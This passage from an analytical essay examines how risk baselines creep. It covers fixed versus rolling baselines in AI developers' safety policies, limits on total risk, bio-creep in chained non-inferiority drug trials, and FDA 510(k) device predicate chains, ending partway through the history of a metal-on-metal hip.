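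The footnote closes a loophole. Suppose a rival has already released a model that can stand in for the specialist. A team with that model no longer needs to recruit anyone, so a developer using a post-AI baseline could say that its own, equally capable model replaces nobody. By that reasoning, no model after the first would cross the threshold. With the baseline fixed at 2023, every model with the same ability crosses the threshold, even if others already have.

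The policy's threshold for automated AI research uses a similar device. Among other conditions, Anthropic would consider it crossed if AI capabilities improved at twice the rate seen without significant help from AI, provided that the automation of research plausibly explained much of the difference. The comparison includes the fastest progress sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. If the company compared each year with the year before, progress could accelerate steadily for a long time without its rate ever doubling from one year to the next.

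A fixed baseline settles when a model needs stronger safeguards, but not how strong they must be. For models that cross the weapons threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, extended to a wider range of uses. It recommends a higher standard for the whole industry: a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. But the company does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't. The risk that remains after safeguards could therefore still drift as models improve, even though Anthropic's threshold can't.

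### What happens as the baseline gets older

The Frontier Model Forum objects that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If someone publishes a detailed manual for a crime in 2026, a strict comparison with 2023 would count a new model as adding risk when it repeats information that anyone can now look up. Defences also improve, so a model that would have got past the email filters of 2023 might be harmless against those of 2026.

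Assessors can avoid both errors by holding only the AI in the baseline fixed and letting everything else change. They would compare today's world plus the new model with today's world minus all AI developed since 2023. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, took this approach. The company could relax a model's safeguards if defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but it could not count the effects of other companies' language models as a reason.

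That comparison gets harder to make every year. To measure what a model adds, researchers need a control group that doesn't use it, but volunteers in 2026 have learned many of their habits from AI. Search engines mix AI-written answers with their ordinary results, and language models wrote some of the new web pages they find. Researchers can download an open-weight model from 2023, but they can't recreate that year's internet, so they must rely more on judgement as the baseline gets older.

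The counterfactual argument is a more serious objection to a fixed baseline. If a careless developer has already published the third fraud model, an equally capable model from a second developer still fails the 2023 comparison, even though holding it back would protect nobody. A fixed baseline measures how much AI has changed the danger since 2023, but not whether one more release will change it again. A regulator has reasons to care about both.

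Keeping a model off the market can even increase harm. Suppose a careful developer's model harms one in a million users a year, and a rival's harms five in a million. If a fixed standard blocks the careful developer's model and its ten million users switch to the rival's, the number of them harmed each year rises from 10 to 50. The Frontier Model Forum worries about this kind of handicap for careful developers, and adds that companies may be unable to sustain static standards without common industry rules or international agreement.

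Most of this objection disappears if the standard also applies to the rival. A developer can also be allowed to release a model that fails the comparison if it adds better safeguards, as in Anthropic's policy. A careful developer then pays for the safeguards, which may be expensive but cost much less than losing the whole market. This option helps less with an open-weight model, because users can remove many of the safeguards after downloading it.

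Even if every model met the same fixed baseline, total risk could still grow as more models came into use, just as it can when new bus fleets are added while the old ones keep running.

### Setting the limit before measuring the difference

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* accepted that assessing marginal risk can help keep restrictions proportionate, but said that companies or regulators must first set a stable threshold of tolerable risk. Without one, they risk a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small increases in risk add up until someone unintentionally releases an unacceptably dangerous technology. The name comes from the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water because no single change is big enough to make it jump.

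An assessor who follows this advice still estimates the marginal risk of a new model, but compares it with the room left under the limit:

existing risk + marginal risk of the new model ≤ limit on total risk

Two models that each add the same small risk can therefore get different verdicts, because the first may use up the remaining room.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sees some value in comparing a new language model with existing models instead of with the web, but warns that risk could easily grow exponentially if developers use existing models as the baseline while more appear every year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most mature safety-critical industries judge the likelihood and severity of harm against criteria set in advance, and have a stable baseline that AI developers lack.

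The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cautions that small increases in risk can add up, but its section on open-weight models drops both the frog analogy and the demand for a threshold of tolerable risk. A policymaker who reads only that section will learn about the problem but not the remedy. The 2025 argument is sound, because unless someone has said how much risk is too much, there is no basis for judging that the small increases have added up to too much.

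### Why small additions can hide a large total

Some critics doubt that the gap between marginal and total risk is ever very large. Only about three to ten companies develop the most advanced models, so one company's marginal risk should be at least a tenth of the total. If the total were intolerable, a tenth of it would probably be intolerable too, and an honest marginal assessment would reveal the problem.

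This is roughly true when the risks are small and independent. Among the ten systems that each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the last one adds nearly a tenth of the total risk.

It fails badly when one disaster would make the others irrelevant. In the extreme example from earlier, each developer independently has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first such system has a 10% chance of being safe. With n developers, the chance of catastrophe is

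0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one developer succeeds. A third developer raises that chance from 96% to 99.2%, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 86.4% to 89.28%. The increase of 2.88 percentage points is less than a thirtieth of the total.

Each of the three developers could make the same calculation about itself, assuming that the other two will carry on, and would correctly report a marginal risk of 2.88 points. Together, the three reports account for 8.64 points of an 89.28% risk. None of them includes the remaining 80.64 points, although the risk would fall to zero if all three developers stopped. Making the separate assessments more precise would not reveal the missing points, since all three are already exact.

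The model is crude: real developers differ, the second system built might matter as much as the first, and few people would accept 80% and 10% as forecasts. But the result depends mainly on the overlap. If the first system had a 99.9% chance of being safe instead of 10%, the total risk would be about 0.1%, and the third developer's share of it would still be less than a thirtieth.

A fixed baseline would show more of the danger than a rolling one. Compared with a world in which nobody builds such a system, any one of the three developers creates a 72% risk, so all three would fail any reasonable test. But the three might agree to stop fairly easily if each could trust the others, because a developer who believed these figures would not want to start first and face a 72% chance of dying. The temptation to continue is much stronger when each developer's own risk is small and the rewards are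 large.

### What a number would have to specify

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the most detailed proposal for numerical limits. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. At the time, AI companies had set no clear limits of this kind and instead used capability thresholds, which are the abilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but a company can choose one without knowing how much risk it permits.

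Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. This rule limits an increase in risk. If each release gets the same allowance over the previous one, the rule permits baseline creep, just as the city's 5% margin for buses did. To limit total risk, the rule would have to cap the sum of the increases across releases.

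Limits in other industries often do not cap total risk. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation guidance under which failures that prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At 100 million flight-hours a year, a fleet exactly at that limit would have one such failure every ten years on average. If traffic doubled, it would have one every five years and still comply. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These limits cannot creep from one design to the next, because they are not set by comparison with an earlier design. But ten plants just within the upper limit could together expose the same person to a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000 a year.

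A limit on total risk must also have a defined period, because a 1% chance of catastrophe per year becomes about 40% over fifty years. It must also be clear which harms count and where. A limit that covers only biological attacks should be lower than one that also covers cyberattacks, because it covers less of the total risk.

Whoever sets a limit on total risk also has to decide how to count severity. One option is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. On this measure, ten deaths every year are equivalent to a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ten thousand deaths. Many people would consider the second much worse, and regulators in several industries set separate limits for the death of an individual and for accidents that kill many people at once. Limits on AI risk could work the same way, with one maximum probability for a disaster that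 kills a thousand people and a far lower one for a disaster that kills a million.

### Estimating the total

A limit on total risk isn't much use unless someone can estimate that risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)* starts with separate scenarios, such as a particular type of criminal attacking a particular type of company. For each one, researchers use historical frequencies, case studies and experts' advice to estimate the risk without language models. They then revise the estimate to include the use of language models. The revised estimate is the total risk for that scenario, and the difference between the two estimates is the risk that language models add.

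This works best where there is a history to draw on. Ransomware attacks are common enough for researchers to know something about how often they happen and what they cost. There is no equivalent record for an AI system escaping human control, and according to the methodology, such scenarios have no baseline in the same sense. Any estimate of the total must combine fairly well-supported figures with others that are little more than expert guesses, and the guesses may concern the worst outcomes.

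Koessler and colleagues think the main objection to their own proposal is that risk estimates are unreliable. AI has caused few major accidents to learn from, and nobody can list every way it might cause one. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about potential attackers and society's weak points.

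A limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and small biases can also accumulate. If an assessor splits a biological attack into five steps and estimates each step's chance of success at half the true figure, the estimate for the whole attack will be 1/32 of the true figure. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, so that no one assessor can easily steer the final result. They also suggest involving outside experts and, if necessary, having regulators make their own estimates.

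Their compromise is to use the risk limit mainly to set capability thresholds. If a government accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a successful attack of a certain kind, and about ten groups a year attempt one, each group's chance of success must stay below 1 in 100,000. If that chance is 1 in a million without AI, safeguards become necessary before any model makes success ten times as likely. Testers can then look for the abilities that would produce such an increase, which is easier than estimating the yearly risk for every new model. But the threshold depends on the assumptions used to set it. If AI encourages a hundred groups to try instead of ten, the same threshold permits ten times the risk.

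Given this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues think a risk limit should inform decisions but not settle them. A company whose estimate exceeds the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories of expected harm, with the response to each fixed in advance. A company would then find it harder to see a result and decide that it was acceptable after all.

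Uncertain estimates are a reason to be cautious about setting an exact limit, but not a reason to prefer a rolling baseline. Assessors who cannot tell whether the total risk is 0.1% or 5% also cannot know that a small increase is harmless. They can still track indicators that tend to rise with the total risk, such as near misses, the number of capable models in use and the number of successful attacks involving AI. A rising trend would be a reason to look again at the limit, even if nobody could say exactly how close it was.

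### Adding up and sharing out the risk

No AI company can work out the total risk alone, because it does not know what its competitors have built but not released, how well they protect their weights, or what their tests have found. Anthropic accepts that the overall risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers", and in its policy it no longer promises to bring the absolute risk from its own models down to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. It thinks third parties should oversee all the relevant developers, decide which of them must submit safety arguments and judge whether those arguments are adequate. If this is done through national regulation, it wants countries to harmonise their rules. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

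Whoever tracks the total risk must also divide the allowance among companies. First come, first served is the simplest rule, but it encourages companies to rush and could leave no room for a later model that is far more useful. Equal shares would give a reckless laboratory as much as a careful one, and would shrink whenever a new company entered the market. A regulator could instead reserve part of the allowance for models with large public benefits, but it would have to judge the benefits as well as the risks.

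How a limit on total risk is divided among hazards matters even when the total stays about the same, as US rules for rocket launches show. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic releases and blast pressure. They later replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Under the old rule, a launch with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 10 from each of the other hazards would have failed, while a launch with 30 from each would have passed. Yet the first launch had the lower total risk, 70 in a million compared with 90. Both pass under the combined limit. A combined limit gives engineers more freedom, but it works only if one authority sees all the figures.

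Separate risks such as these can be added together, but overlapping risks cannot. Banerjee and Raju (2026) face this problem on a smaller scale in *CENTRY*, where they set limits for the parts of one AI system by dividing its expected harm among its data, hardware and models. Because the parts interact, they describe the division as an operational one that makes no claim about independent causes. The same problem arises when dividing risk among developers. In the three-developer example, the total risk is 89.28%. Each developer creates a 72% risk on its own, which would add up to 216%, but adds only 2.88 points if it comes last, which would add up to 8.64%. Since the three are identical, a regulator could assign each a third of the total, or 29.76 points. With real companies there would be no such obvious division, and each would favour the method that gave it the smallest share.

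A limit on total risk is hardest to defend when the world has already exceeded it. A simple rule would then refuse every new model that adds any risk, while leaving the most dangerous existing ones in use. The argument for marginal risk is most persuasive here, because the rule would burden the newest developer for risks that others created. But a regulator could apply the limit to existing models too, by requiring better safeguards for the closed models that contribute most to the total. The broader defences that supporters of marginal risk favour would also lower the total and make room for new models, and the limit would give regulators a way to judge whether those defences were keeping up with added risk.

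## Do chains of small allowances drift in practice? Evidence from drug trials

Medical statisticians have studied this question more precisely than anyone else, because drug regulators often approve a new treatment on evidence that it is not much worse than an old one. They call baseline creep "bio-creep", and usually mean a loss of benefit rather than an increase in harm. For a patient with pneumonia, the distinction hardly matters, because a weaker antibiotic means a higher chance of dying.

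### How a non-inferiority trial works

The most direct way to test a drug is to compare it with a placebo. But if a treatment already prevents deaths or serious injuries, it would be unethical to withhold it from half the patients. Researchers instead compare the new drug with the existing one, called the comparator or active control. A new drug that works slightly less well may still be worth having if it is safer, cheaper or easier to take. A non-inferiority trial tests whether any loss of effectiveness is small enough to accept.

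If d is the new drug's effect minus the old drug's, and Δ is the margin, the two hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: d ≤ −Δ (the new drug is worse by at least the margin).
- Alternative hypothesis: d > −Δ (any loss is smaller than the margin).

In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that the drugs are equal and look for evidence of a difference. Here they assume that the new drug is unacceptably worse and look for evidence against that. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for d, and the drug passes if the whole interval lies above −Δ. A drug that is worse by exactly the margin then has a 2.5% chance of passing.

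Because the trial has no placebo group, researchers must work out the new drug's benefit indirectly:

new drug versus placebo = (new drug versus old drug) + (old drug versus placebo)

The first term comes from the new trial and the second from earlier trials, which may be decades old. The sum is therefore correct only if the old drug still works as well as it did then. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. Suppose an antibiotic once cured 30 more patients in every 100 than a placebo did, but bacterial resistance has since cut that to 8. A new drug that does nothing would now be only 8 points worse than the antibiotic, so it could pass a large enough trial with a margin of 10 points.

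Careless trials can cause the same mistake. If patients skip their pills or switch treatments, the two groups' results become more alike. This makes success less likely in a trial meant to prove that a drug is better, but it can help a bad drug pass a non-inferiority trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if only 10% of participants cross over to the other treatment, the chance of a false pass can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Schumi and Wittes, in *Through the looking glass*, point out that a non-inferiority trial has no internal check on whether it could have detected a difference.

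### Three trials that all pass

Suppose 40% of patients recover with a placebo and 70% with drug A. Three companies then introduce drugs B, C and D, each tested against the one before it with 2,500 patients per group and a margin of 10 percentage points. Each new drug's recovery rate is 7 points lower than its predecessor's, and for simplicity each trial measures the true rates exactly.

| Trial | Old drug cures | New drug cures | 95% interval for the difference | New drug's benefit over placebo |
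| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B against A | 70% | 63% | −9.6 to −4.4 points | 23 points |
| C against B | 63% | 56% | −9.7 to −4.3 points | 16 points |
| D against C | 56% | 49% | −9.8 to −4.2 points | 9 points |

All three drugs pass, even though each interval lies entirely below zero, which is strong evidence that each new drug is worse than the one before it. By the end of the chain, D has lost 21 of the original 30 points of benefit. A direct comparison of C with A would have shown a loss of 14 points and ended the chain there.

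This outcome is less likely than the table suggests, because trials don't measure true rates exactly and a drug that is 7 points worse will often appear worse than that. With 2,500 patients per group, the probability that all three drugs pass is about one in five. It falls below 1% with 500 per group, because the intervals are much wider. A margin therefore allows much less drift when the trial is small, provided the manufacturer has to prove the loss is within it.

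### What the US approval record shows

D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan warned early about bio-creep in *Non-inferiority trials* (2003), a paper on their experience as academic consultants in statistics. Members of the US Congress later asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was doing to prevent it. According to The Pink Sheet's *GAO to report on non-inferiority trials*, the request mentioned Ketek, an antibiotic whose label had recently changed after reports of liver damage.

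GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) examined 175 applications for new kinds of drugs that companies submitted between fiscal years 2002 and 2009. Of these, 43 included at least one non-inferiority trial. The FDA approved 18 of the 43 mainly on the strength of such trials, approved 11 on other evidence, and turned down 14. Twelve of the 18 were antimicrobial drugs. Margins mostly ranged from 5% to 20%, and 10% was the most common.

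FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) reported that GAO's review had found no evidence of bio-creep. This finding is more reassuring about the FDA's procedures than about the drugs, because GAO had looked for warning signs in the trials' design, such as poorly chosen comparators, and acknowledged that nobody can determine whether bio-creep has occurred without a placebo group. A chain begins when a comparator has itself gained approval through a trial against another active drug, as some of these had.

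But FDA officials also told GAO that later trials would most likely use the original comparator again, unless the newer drug had proved superior. If the FDA applies this best-so-far baseline consistently, a chain like the one from A to D cannot get past its first step, because C and D would both have to be tested against A.

### Simulated chains of eleven trials

Statisticians cannot learn a drug's true effect from real trials, so they use simulations in which they choose the true effects themselves. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of eleven trials. In the first trial, patients on a placebo suffered the outcome the drug was meant to prevent, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. The drug is better when this ratio is higher, and has no effect when it is 1.

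In each of the next ten trials, a new drug with a randomly drawn effect faced an approved one, normally the drug with the best estimated effect so far. Each group had 500 patients, and the trial ended after 100, 376 or 500 of these outcomes, which statisticians call events. To pass, the new drug had to show that it preserved at least half of the comparator's benefit over placebo. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, this means showing that

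(new versus old) + ½ × (old versus placebo) > 0

They varied the average quality of the new drugs, the spread in quality, the size of the trials, the choice of comparator and the method of analysis. They also broke the constancy assumption by having the drugs work in only some patients and changing the share of those patients between trials. That share either varied randomly or fell steadily from 95% to 45%, as it might if patients stopped joining trials once they found a treatment that worked.

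Everson-Stewart and Emerson ran each combination 1,000 times. They counted the chains that approved at least one ineffective drug (a ratio of 1.10 or less) or harmful drug (a ratio below 1). The table shows the worst results across nine combinations of the new drugs' average quality and range.

| Setting | Events per trial | Chains approving an ineffective drug | Chains approving a harmful drug |
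| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug effects stay constant | 100 | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Drug effects stay constant | 500 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Share of patients helped varies randomly | 100 | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Share of patients helped varies randomly | 500 | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Share of patients helped falls steadily | 100 | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Share of patients helped falls steadily | 500 | 10.2% | 1.2% |

When effects were constant, bio-creep was rare. In a typical setting, where the new drugs had an average ratio of 1.36 and each trial ended after 100 events, only 0.6% of chains approved an ineffective drug. The standard treatment tended to fluctuate rather than steadily decline, and its median ratio was still 1.5 after eleven trials.

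Statistical uncertainty explains part of this. The rule let a new drug lose up to half of the old drug's benefit, but researchers had to show that it had lost no more than that. If the first trial had estimated the old drug's effect correctly, a new drug tested with 100 events had to look about 27% better than the old one to pass, while one tested with 500 events had to look about as good. Everson-Stewart and Emerson did a similar calculation for a real trial of two lung cancer drugs, pemetrexed and docetaxel. Under their rule, pemetrexed would have had to look about 1% better than docetaxel, because earlier research had measured docetaxel's benefit imprecisely.

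The risk rose when constancy failed, and larger trials gave less protection if the decline was steady. A larger trial measures the difference between two drugs more precisely, but it can't correct an outdated estimate of how well the old drug works.

Errors in the first trial also affected later comparisons. In one of the settings with a steady decline, the first drug's average estimated ratio was about 1.93 in chains that later approved an ineffective drug and 1.74 in the others, although the true ratio was never above 1.5. An inflated first estimate makes every later drug look better against placebo than it is. Half of the chains that approved an ineffective drug did not do so until the ninth trial or later.

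*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) was less reassuring, warning that the risk of approving insufficiently effective drugs "may be great" even if the standard drug's effect stays constant. The two studies disagree mainly because they defined failure differently. The 2015 simulations counted as a failure any drug that preserved less than a required share of the comparator's effect. Their example was pneumonia, where patients could die if doctors gave them an antibiotic clearly weaker than the best one available.

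Everson-Stewart and Emerson do not count a drug with a ratio of 1.15 as ineffective, even though it has lost about two-thirds of the first drug's benefit on their scale. In their typical setting, about 5% of approved drugs preserved less than half of that benefit. The 2010 results are reassuring for a regulator who only wants to keep useless drugs off the market, but the 2015 warning matters for one who wants to preserve what earlier drugs achieved.

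### It depends on which drugs enter the chain

As with the buses, successive drugs can get better despite a wide margin if most candidates are better than the current treatment. If most are slightly worse, a few of those will be accepted at each step.

*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) examined the margins of 174 trials from registers and four leading medical journals. Among trials with a yes-or-no outcome, the median margin would have allowed a cure rate of 80% to fall to about 70%. Gladstone and Vach simulated 10,000 similar trials for each real one to estimate how often a treatment that passed would be worse than its comparator.

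The answer depended on how many of the new treatments they assumed were worse than their comparators. If half were worse, an average of 36% of those that passed would be worse. If 69% were worse, 52% of those that passed would be, and if 84% were worse, 68% would be. The trials filtered out some inferior treatments in every case, but when most candidates were inferior, most of those that passed were still inferior.

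Gladstone and Vach concentrated on the middle case. Under this case, a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse than its comparator, and the chance was above one half in 64% of trials. These results come from a model and do not show that 56% of approved treatments were worse. Gladstone and Vach cite two reviews of actual non-inferiority trials, including one of their own, that found an average true difference close to zero. This makes the optimistic case, in which half the candidates are worse, more realistic than the middle case. If 64% of accepted treatments are better than their comparators, and the margin mostly screens out large losses but not large gains, chains should improve on average.

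Treatments can still get worse in particular fields even if they don't on average across all of medicine. In the middle case, the median chance that a passing treatment was worse was 40% in cancer trials, but 63% in psychiatry and diabetes. The average difference is also measured against the comparators of the time, so an average of zero doesn't show whether those comparators were already weaker than older drugs.

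In Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations, the risk of approving an ineffective drug depended heavily on whether the effectiveness of new drugs followed that of the current standard. In one setting, new drugs had an average ratio of 1.36 and varied little, while the share of patients helped fell steadily. No chain led to the approval of an ineffective drug. The researchers then made the average follow the current standard, so that new drugs were typically a little worse than the standard at the time, and with trials of 100 events, 23.3% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug. New drugs could follow the standard this way if companies kept adapting the latest drug to make it cheaper or easier to take, and each adaptation made it slightly less effective.

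When new drugs varied widely, however, letting their average follow the standard reduced bio-creep. Some candidates were much better than the standard, and when one of them replaced it, the average for the next candidates rose too.

### Which remedies work

Comparing each new drug with the best one available is the simplest remedy, and the 2015 simulation study recommends it. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) says that when the aim is to show that a drug is not much worse than existing ones, the comparison of most interest is usually with the best available treatment. Public consultation on the draft closed in May 2026.

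Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that the choice of comparator made little difference, at least while drug effects stayed constant. The worst rate of ineffective approvals was 6.0% whether chains used the drug with the best estimated effect or whichever approved drug gave a useless product its best chance of passing. Under their rule, the margin shrinks with the comparator's estimated benefit, which removes much of the advantage of choosing a weak one. If the margin is always ten points, a weak comparator helps a useless product much more. The drug that looks best may also rank first because of a lucky trial, so using the best drug so far as the baseline requires a good estimate of each drug's effect as well as a ranking.

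A second remedy is to require each drug to preserve a share of the original benefit. In the European draft's example, earlier trials put the comparator's benefit over placebo between 10 and 16 points. The regulator starts from the lower figure, so a margin of 4 preserves at least 6 of the 10 points, or 60%. But if each new drug only has to preserve 60% of the previous drug's benefit, the third new drug may have only 21.6% of the original benefit. To stop the drift, the share must be measured against the original drug, or the best one since. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine prevention, recommends tying margins at least partly to the comparator's original placebo trials.

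The same compounding can occur in HIV prevention. In *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives*, Olivas-Martinez, Gao and Janes (2025) consider a future trial against long-acting cabotegravir, an injection that prevents an estimated 92.8% of infections among women in sub-Saharan Africa. To preserve half of this effect on the logarithmic scale, a new drug must prevent at least 73.2% of infections. If each later drug had to preserve only half of its predecessor's effect, the minimum would fall to 48% and then 28%. Out of every 1,000 infections expected without prevention, 72 would still occur with cabotegravir, and about 720 could occur with the third successor.

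Regulators can also set a minimum effect against placebo, whatever the comparator achieves. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues propose this as an alternative for the HIV trial, with a floor of 30%, the standard in earlier placebo-controlled trials. A drug that prevented 30% of infections would preserve only 13.6% of cabotegravir's effect on the logarithmic scale. It could still be valuable to people who cannot get the injection or will not take it, but it would be a poor replacement for people who can and will. The floor prevents a chain from ending in a useless drug, but most of the benefit can still be lost.

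The chain from A to D has the same weakness. Suppose the original trial of drug A also had 2,500 patients per group. Adding the results of all four trials gives D a benefit over placebo of 9 points, with a 95% interval from about 3.6 to 14.4. D would therefore pass a test of whether it is better than placebo, but fail one that required half of A's benefit. The interval is about twice as wide as that of any single trial because each trial adds its own uncertainty. If D's assessor treated C's benefit as exactly 16 points, the result would look far more certain than it is.

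Treating the old drug's estimated effect as exact was the most damaging mistake in Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations. When the share of patients helped was falling and new drugs followed the current standard, the worst rate of ineffective approvals was 23.3% with the correct analysis. With this mistake, the rate rose to 44%, and up to 36% of chains approved a harmful drug.

These rules all still depend on the constancy assumption, but Olivas-Martinez and colleagues give a way to measure how much error in that assumption a trial can tolerate. For the test that preserves half of cabotegravir's effect, one design would need 7,208 participants, but it keeps the false-approval rate at 2.5% only if cabotegravir still prevents at least 92.8% of infections. A second design, which assumes in advance that the figure has fallen to 86.8%, would need 10,090 participants, 40% more, but it keeps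 the rate within that limit if the true figure is anywhere above 86.8%.

The most reliable solution is to avoid the chain. The European draft describes a trial with three groups (new drug, old drug and placebo) as scientifically ideal, though often hard to justify ethically. A related problem arises when researchers look for the shortest course of treatment that still works. If they test each shorter course against the last one that passed, the cure rate can creep downwards. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this by testing all the lengths in one trial, so each result refers to the same patients and conditions.

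### Applying the lessons to AI and other safety claims

According to the European Medicines Agency, the usual regulatory aim of a non-inferiority comparison is to show that a new drug is better than a placebo. Comparing it with the old drug is a way to estimate that benefit, which the regulator then weighs against the new drug's risks. Many safety claims about AI systems go no further than "no worse than the last system". An assessor could follow the medical practice by adding up the estimated differences, with their uncertainties, along the whole chain back to a fixed reference, such as a world without modern AI.

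For AI models, that sum would rest on weaker evidence. Drug trials can count deaths and recoveries among hundreds of patients randomly assigned to each drug. Few AI safety comparisons have randomised data, and the controlled experiments mostly measure substitutes, such as whether volunteers complete one step of a simulated attack. Drug regulators also use substitute measures, in at least one main trial for 12 of the 18 drugs that GAO studied. The experts who commented on this practice told GAO that using such measures in non-inferiority trials increases uncertainty about how well a drug really works.

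Constancy is also harder to defend for AI models than for drugs. A drug's effect may change over years as bacteria evolve or other care improves, but an AI model's effect on risk can change within months as users find new ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. If a developer estimated the previous model's risk before those changes, adding a small difference to that old estimate will understate the new model's risk, even if the developer measured the difference carefully.

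Two features of AI testing could make drift easier than in medicine. First, developers can cheaply run a model through thousands of automated questions, so statistical uncertainty doesn't take up most of the margin, as it does in drug trials. A precise test will reliably stop a model that is worse by more than the margin, but it will also pass nearly every model that is worse by less. Second, if testers fail to elicit the full capabilities of either model, the two will look alike, just as two drugs do when patients don't take their pills. Testers can check for this by including a model known to be more dangerous and confirming that the test detects the difference.

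The reassuring evidence about drugs also depends on new candidates being, on average, about as good as their comparators. Reviews of many trials found this for drugs, but it cannot be assumed for AI models, whose developers adapt earlier systems and add capabilities that may increase the risk. The simulated chains also began with a trial against a placebo, while a chain of safety claims may not begin with a comparable measurement. If nobody measured the first system's risk, there is no original estimate to add later differences to.

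## Medical devices approved by comparison with earlier devices

Many American medical devices belong to chains that began without any such measurement. Before selling a new device of moderate risk in the United States, a manufacturer usually has to convince the FDA that the device is equivalent to one already on the market. This route is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires manufacturers to notify the agency. Jeffrey Shapiro, a lawyer who defends the system, estimates in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014) that about 98% of reviewed devices take this route.

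### How the 510(k) route works

Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices in May 1976. The law divided devices into three classes according to how much control they needed. Toothbrushes are in class I, infusion pumps are in class II, and class III contains the riskiest devices and those the FDA has not yet classified. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must use clinical data to show that the device itself is safe and effective. The FDA explains in *The 510(k) Program* (2014) that a new device automatically falls into class III unless it qualifies for an exception.

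The main exception was for a new device "substantially equivalent" to one sold before the law took effect. Without it, the makers of existing devices would have had an advantage over newcomers while the FDA classified devices. Congress expected the exception to be minor and temporary. But classification took 14 years, the FDA issued few of the performance standards Congress had planned for class II, and the exception became the main route to market.

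The law did not define "substantially equivalent". According to the Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011), the FDA read the term broadly and let manufacturers compare a new device with one that had itself passed by comparison, which officials called piggybacking. Congress wrote the practice into law in 1990, so manufacturers no longer had to connect each device to one from before 1976. Congress intended the baseline to move. According to a House of Representatives report, the standard of safety would now "evolve slowly as the prevailing level on the market changes".

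A review has five main steps:

1. The manufacturer names at least one predicate, the older device with which the FDA will compare the new one.
2. The FDA checks that both devices have the same intended use.
3. It compares their design, materials, energy source and other technical features. If these are the same, the new device passes.
4. If they differ, the FDA asks whether the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If they do, the device fails. For example, a device that holds the airway open from inside the throat cannot be the predicate for one that pulls on the neck from outside with a vacuum, because the second could affect nerves that the first never touches.
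5. Otherwise, the FDA examines test data to decide whether the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

A device that passes joins the predicate's class and can serve as a predicate itself. A device that fails goes into class III.

The law requires a new device to be "as safe and effective" as the old one, with no margin for being worse. If every judgement were correct, no device in the chain could be worse than the first. But when Shapiro wrote, the FDA was requesting clinical data for fewer than 10% of submissions, so reviewers mostly had to infer how a device would perform in patients from its design and from laboratory or animal tests. Manufacturers also had not had to prove that the first devices in the chains were safe. The Institute of Medicine observed that a 510(k) review compares a new device with one "whose safety and effectiveness may never have been assessed".

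Manufacturers also choose their own predicates. They don't have to pick the best device available, as a best-so-far baseline would require, or even one that is still on sale. The law excludes a device only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded, so a manufacturer's own recall doesn't disqualify it. The FDA estimated that 29% of the devices it had cleared had never gone on sale or were no longer available, but other manufacturers could still cite them.

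### How a metal hip passed without a clinical trial

The ASR XL was an artificial hip made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. A metal ball attached to the thigh bone turned inside a metal cup in the pelvis. Metal-on-metal hips were in class III, but the 1976 law let some class III devices use the 510(k) route until the FDA required full approval for them. At the end of 2012, the FDA still had not required it for 19 types of device, including these hips.

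*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, New England Journal of Medicine, 2013) traces the ASR XL's predicates back more than five decades, through 95 devices. The chain began with three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, according to the researchers' account quoted in RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). The manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

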